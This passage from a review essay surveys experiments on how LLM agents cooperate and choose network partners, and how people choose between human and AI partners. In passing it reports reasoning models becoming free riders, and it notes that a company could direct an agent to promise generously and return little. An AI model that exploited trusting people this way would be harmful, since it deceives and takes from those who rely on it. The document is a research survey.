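All three networks gained links in the mixed groups. The average rose to 6.5 on the ring, 5.75 on the network with hubs and 5 on the random network. We would expect this from the payoffs, since holding a link cost nothing. When 70 percent of agents cooperate, a link to a random partner earns a cooperator an average of 2 cents a round (0.7 × 10 − 5) and a defector 7. All-Mistral and all-Llama3 groups also tended to add links, while all-Gemma3 groups, which cooperated less, lost them.

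The instructions made more difference than the starting network. Agents cooperated 65 percent of the time with neutral instructions, 93 percent when asked to maximise the wealth of society, and 89 percent when asked to maximise their own wealth. The last figure is odd because defecting earns more in any single round. The agents may have worked out that defectors lose partners, or they may have taken any mention of wealth as a hint to cooperate. Running the same game with fixed links would help to decide between these explanations, but agents could change links in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether partner choice raised cooperation.

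The four models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far behind the leading models of late 2026. I think the table shows how much small models differ from one another, but it is a poor guide to what current ones would do.

### Links that follow reputations

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that has a comparison group, though not the one we would want most. It simulated 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents began without links, and some were described as public-spirited and others as self-interested. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

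After each game, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and of its own standing, and scored each from −1 to 1. It then decided whether to stay linked to the partner. It could also gossip about the partner to a third agent, which might then cut its own link to that partner. The model made all these decisions from a prompt, with no formula for turning scores into links.

Over the last five rounds, agents with the whole system, including written reputations and gossip, cooperated 93 percent of the time. Removing gossip lowered this only to 90 percent. With gossip but no written reputations, the rate was 46 percent and varied widely between runs. With neither, it was 9 percent. Under the whole system, cooperators formed a cluster and cut off the defectors.

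The agents at 9 percent still had a memory and could still form links, so the freedom to link was clearly not enough for cooperation. People in the Madrid experiment also stopped cooperating when they couldn't tell which neighbour had defected. But the reputation system both informs the choice of partners and makes every agent repeatedly write down how others probably see it. Writing this down might raise cooperation even on a fixed network, but Ren and colleagues did not test that.

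Another objection, raised in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), is that the system relies on altruistic agents that the researchers included at the start. In that paper's own method, self-interested agents pass on open-ended comments about one another instead of scores. Gossip among Ren and colleagues' agents was also about 90 percent positive, unlike human gossip, which may be why removing it made so little difference.

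### Newer models, and how far they resemble people

Studies of newer models have mostly tested behaviour in dilemmas separately from the choice of links. The results on behaviour give little reason to expect better models to cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents played a public goods game and could choose which institution to play under. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to become free riders. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents typically defected in the prisoner's dilemma but started to cooperate when researchers described their partner as more similar to them. This resembles assortment, because two agents that run on the same model and nearly always make the same choice can each expect about b − c from cooperating and about zero from defecting.

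*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models can stand in for people in the kind of experiment described earlier. It repeats the large network experiment that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran with people in 2012, keeping the fixed networks and the payoffs (7 or 10 from a cooperating neighbour, nothing from a defecting one) but replacing the players with nine different models. The models produced very different levels of cooperation under identical rules.

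A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results, reproducing the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. On the square grid, its agents cooperated 29 percent of the time on average, compared with 37 percent for people. Individual agents differed much less than people did, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points instead of 17, and they responded differently to their neighbours' choices. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had picked this model because it fitted the human data on the grid, so its similar average there is weak evidence that it makes decisions as people do. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random improved the match in some respects but did not correct how the rest responded to neighbours.

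The comparison in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) is the most damaging for partner choice. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 percent when partners were shuffled. Most of the models did not react this way. Qwen cooperated in every round with both fixed and shuffled partners, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 percent when partners were shuffled. Gemma's fell the most, from 93 to 88 percent. These models mostly didn't behave differently when they had a relationship to lose, and the threat of losing a partner can only make an agent cooperate if it does.

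A language model may also be repeating what it has read about the prisoner's dilemma. Textbooks cover the game, its usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the strengths of Tit for Tat, and the 2012 experiment is in print. Changing the payoffs doesn't fully solve this problem if the prompt still uses the words "cooperate" and "defect". Better tests would disguise the game as something else and check that the result holds across several wordings.

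### Whom language models link to when there is no dilemma

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, tested whom models would link to without having them play a game. They used four models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, they built networks of 200 agents by adding one at a time. Each new agent saw the existing network and chose another agent to link to. All the models preferred agents that already had many links, a pattern called preferential attachment, and the more capable models had a stronger preference than GPT-3.5.

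In a second test, with two loosely connected groups of 25 agents, the models tended to choose their partners' partners. In a third, each of 50 agents had a hobby, a home location and a favourite colour, and chose up to five others. Agents linked to those who shared their traits. A shared colour influenced their choices about as much as a shared hobby, and a shared lucky number influenced them less.

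The setting changed these preferences. With data from real networks, models favoured similar people and friends of friends on Facebook, but in a company they favoured well-connected people who were unlike them, often managers. Just calling the setting a school, or showing how many links each agent had but not to whom, changed the shape of the network.

A preference for similar agents can split a network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million decisions from four models and grew networks from 4 to 1,500 members. Each newcomer had an attribute such as political orientation, saw 10 or 50 random members, and had to link to two, three or five of them. Political orientation and religious practice divided the networks most, while age and gender had a more gradual effect.

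The prompt gave only a meaningless code name, the number of connections and the one trait under study for each member. The model could base its choice only on popularity and similarity, so a strong preference for one or both was hard to avoid. The experiment compares traits with each other fairly well, but it probably overstates how much any of them would matter to agents who knew more about each other.

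In both studies the models only added links. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let links gain or lose relative strength while a network of 100 agents answered questions from partial evidence or debated the answers. The agents were of two types, which differed in their model or in the role their prompt gave them, and the four founders included two of each type. At each step, one agent sent another a message arguing for a connection, and the receiver decided how much weight to give the connection. The program then rescaled these weights so that every step added the same total.

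Some types of agent became more central than others and stayed that way. When the types were a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, the stronger one usually became central, and correct evidence spread. With certain roles in the prompts, the weaker agents became central instead, which Zhang and Krishnamurthy call a glass-ceiling effect, and false statements spread further. Reinforcing central agents' advantage improved the group's answers in the first case and worsened them in the second.

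However, the program chose which agents would meet, and it picked already prominent types more often. Part of the rich-get-richer pattern therefore comes from the rules. The models determined how much weight each message got, and so which type got ahead.

### Contact that narrows to pairs

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, criticise network studies for giving agents a list of candidates, and they criticise simulations of agent societies for drawing conclusions from a single run. They put 50 agents with different personas and written memories into a closed world with a public feed, private messages and group chats. The agents had no goals and could contact anyone or no one. Most runs used Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. The researchers ran the same world ten times, for about 70 simulated hours each time.

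In every run, nearly all the agents were in touch during the first hours, and contact then shrank to a few pairs. Each hour, a pair in contact had a 56.5 percent chance of falling silent and a 4.2 percent chance of becoming a lasting pair, defined as at least seven consecutive hours of contact. About 7 percent of pairs that started talking became lasting pairs before going quiet. A silent pair had a 1.4 percent chance per hour of starting again. A lasting pair had an 81 percent chance of remaining one, so these pairs often stayed in contact for hours but seldom for the whole run.

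Skyrms and Pemantle's forgetful visitors also settled into pairs. But no payoffs were involved here, so the result says nothing about defectors.

The same pairs formed again in different runs more often than expected by chance, even after allowing for some agents being more sociable than others. Similar personalities hardly predicted who would pair up, and agents showed no preference for others from their region, in contrast to Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's findings. The emotions agents expressed in their first two hours of contact were a better predictor. Pairs whose emotions were similar and unusually strong became lasting pairs 1.24 times as often as the average pair.

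Alisch and colleagues also tried other models. Agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model from Google, had more contacts and kept more lasting partners, though they took part in the world only superficially. Only the original set-up, with Qwen3.5, had the same pairs meeting again more often than the agents' sociability explains. The narrowing of contact is therefore well supported for that set-up, but the number of lasting partners depends on the model.

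### A network outside the laboratory

The Pilot Protocol is a communication network for AI agents in which two agents can exchange messages only after both agree to trust each other. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analyses a snapshot from 11 February 2026, when the network had 626 members. Most ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for autonomous agents, and according to Calin they had found and installed the protocol without human direction.

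The members had 1,567 links, or about five each, and the best-connected had 39. The largest component contained 412 agents, or 66 percent, and the next largest had 36. There were also 22 pairs, 4 groups of three and 66 agents with no links to others. Calin gives a total of 104 components, which implies ten more that held the other 56 agents. Two partners of the same agent were about 47 times as likely to be linked to each other as in a random network with the same number of links.

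The network contains pairs, a large connected group and isolated agents, but this doesn't test the models in which a cost determines which of these structures forms. Calin had data from a single moment and could not tell whether the pairs were stable or had just joined. The messages are encrypted, so nobody can tell whether linked agents helped each other or even used their links. Agents often linked to others with neighbouring addresses, which the network assigns in order of registration. Calin interprets this as a preference for agents that arrived at the same time, but one owner setting up a batch of agents would produce the same pattern. Some 401 agents had linked to themselves, which suggests that scripts made some of the links. Calin's company runs the network. An outside analysis with dated links would settle several of these points.

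### People choosing between human and AI partners

People can also choose AI agents as partners. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) reports experiments in which people played alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning. How warm and competent an agent seemed affected whether people preferred it, even after accounting for the score they achieved with it.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies, with 975 people from Britain and the United States, in which human and AI candidates competed to be chosen as partners. Each mixed group of 15 had five human selectors, five human candidates and five AI candidates running on GPT-4o. In each round, a selector with 10 points sent the same question to two candidates and read their replies. The selector could keep the points or give them to one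 candidate. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as it liked.

Bots returned 19.1 points on average and human candidates 11.4. A selector therefore gained about 9 points by choosing a bot and little more than 1 by choosing a person. The selectors' choices took a long time to reflect this, and the rest of the time they kept their points:

| Condition | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
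|---|---|---|
| Identities hidden, first study | 41% | 45% |
| Identities shown, rounds 1–2 of 10 | 36% | 53% |
| Identities shown, rounds 6–10 of 10 | 54% | 39% |
| Identities hidden, rounds 10–18 of 18 | 50% | 41% |

In the first study, the selectors could have recognised the bots by their replies, which were two and a half times as long as people's. Choosing whoever wrote more would have found the most profitable candidate in 76 percent of rounds, but even in the second half of the game the selectors found that candidate in only 63 percent. They expected nearly the same from both kinds of candidate because they attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's stinginess to bots.

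Labels removed much of this confusion, but at first they biased selectors against bots, even though selectors expected bots to return at least as much as people. As selectors learned about bots and people separately, they chose bots more often.

Human candidates did little to compete. In the second study, they returned less as selectors chose them less often. Selectors met candidates anonymously and in new combinations each round, so a generous person could improve only the reputation of humans as a group. The bottom types in Stallen and colleagues' experiment had the same problem. If selectors had seen each candidate's record, as participants did in most of the rewiring experiments, generous people might have kept more of their partners.

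Jiang and colleagues gave five other leading models the same instructions and got similar behaviour, so the bots' generosity was not unique to GPT-4o. But that generosity does depend on the instructions, which only explained the rules. A company could tell its agent to promise a lot and return little, and it could then easily exploit selectors who had learned to trust the label.

The selectors in this game could only decide whom to trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, people can also take advantage of a generous partner, and an agent that always cooperates does less well there. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether that partner was a machine. They cooperated as much with agents designed to be fair as with other people, but less with selfish agents and agents that always cooperated. The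 researchers assigned the partners, so nobody could leave a bad one or seek out a good one.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, each of whom played a single trust game or prisoner's dilemma. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike. The early preference for human partners in Jiang and colleagues' studies might therefore be weaker or absent in Japan.
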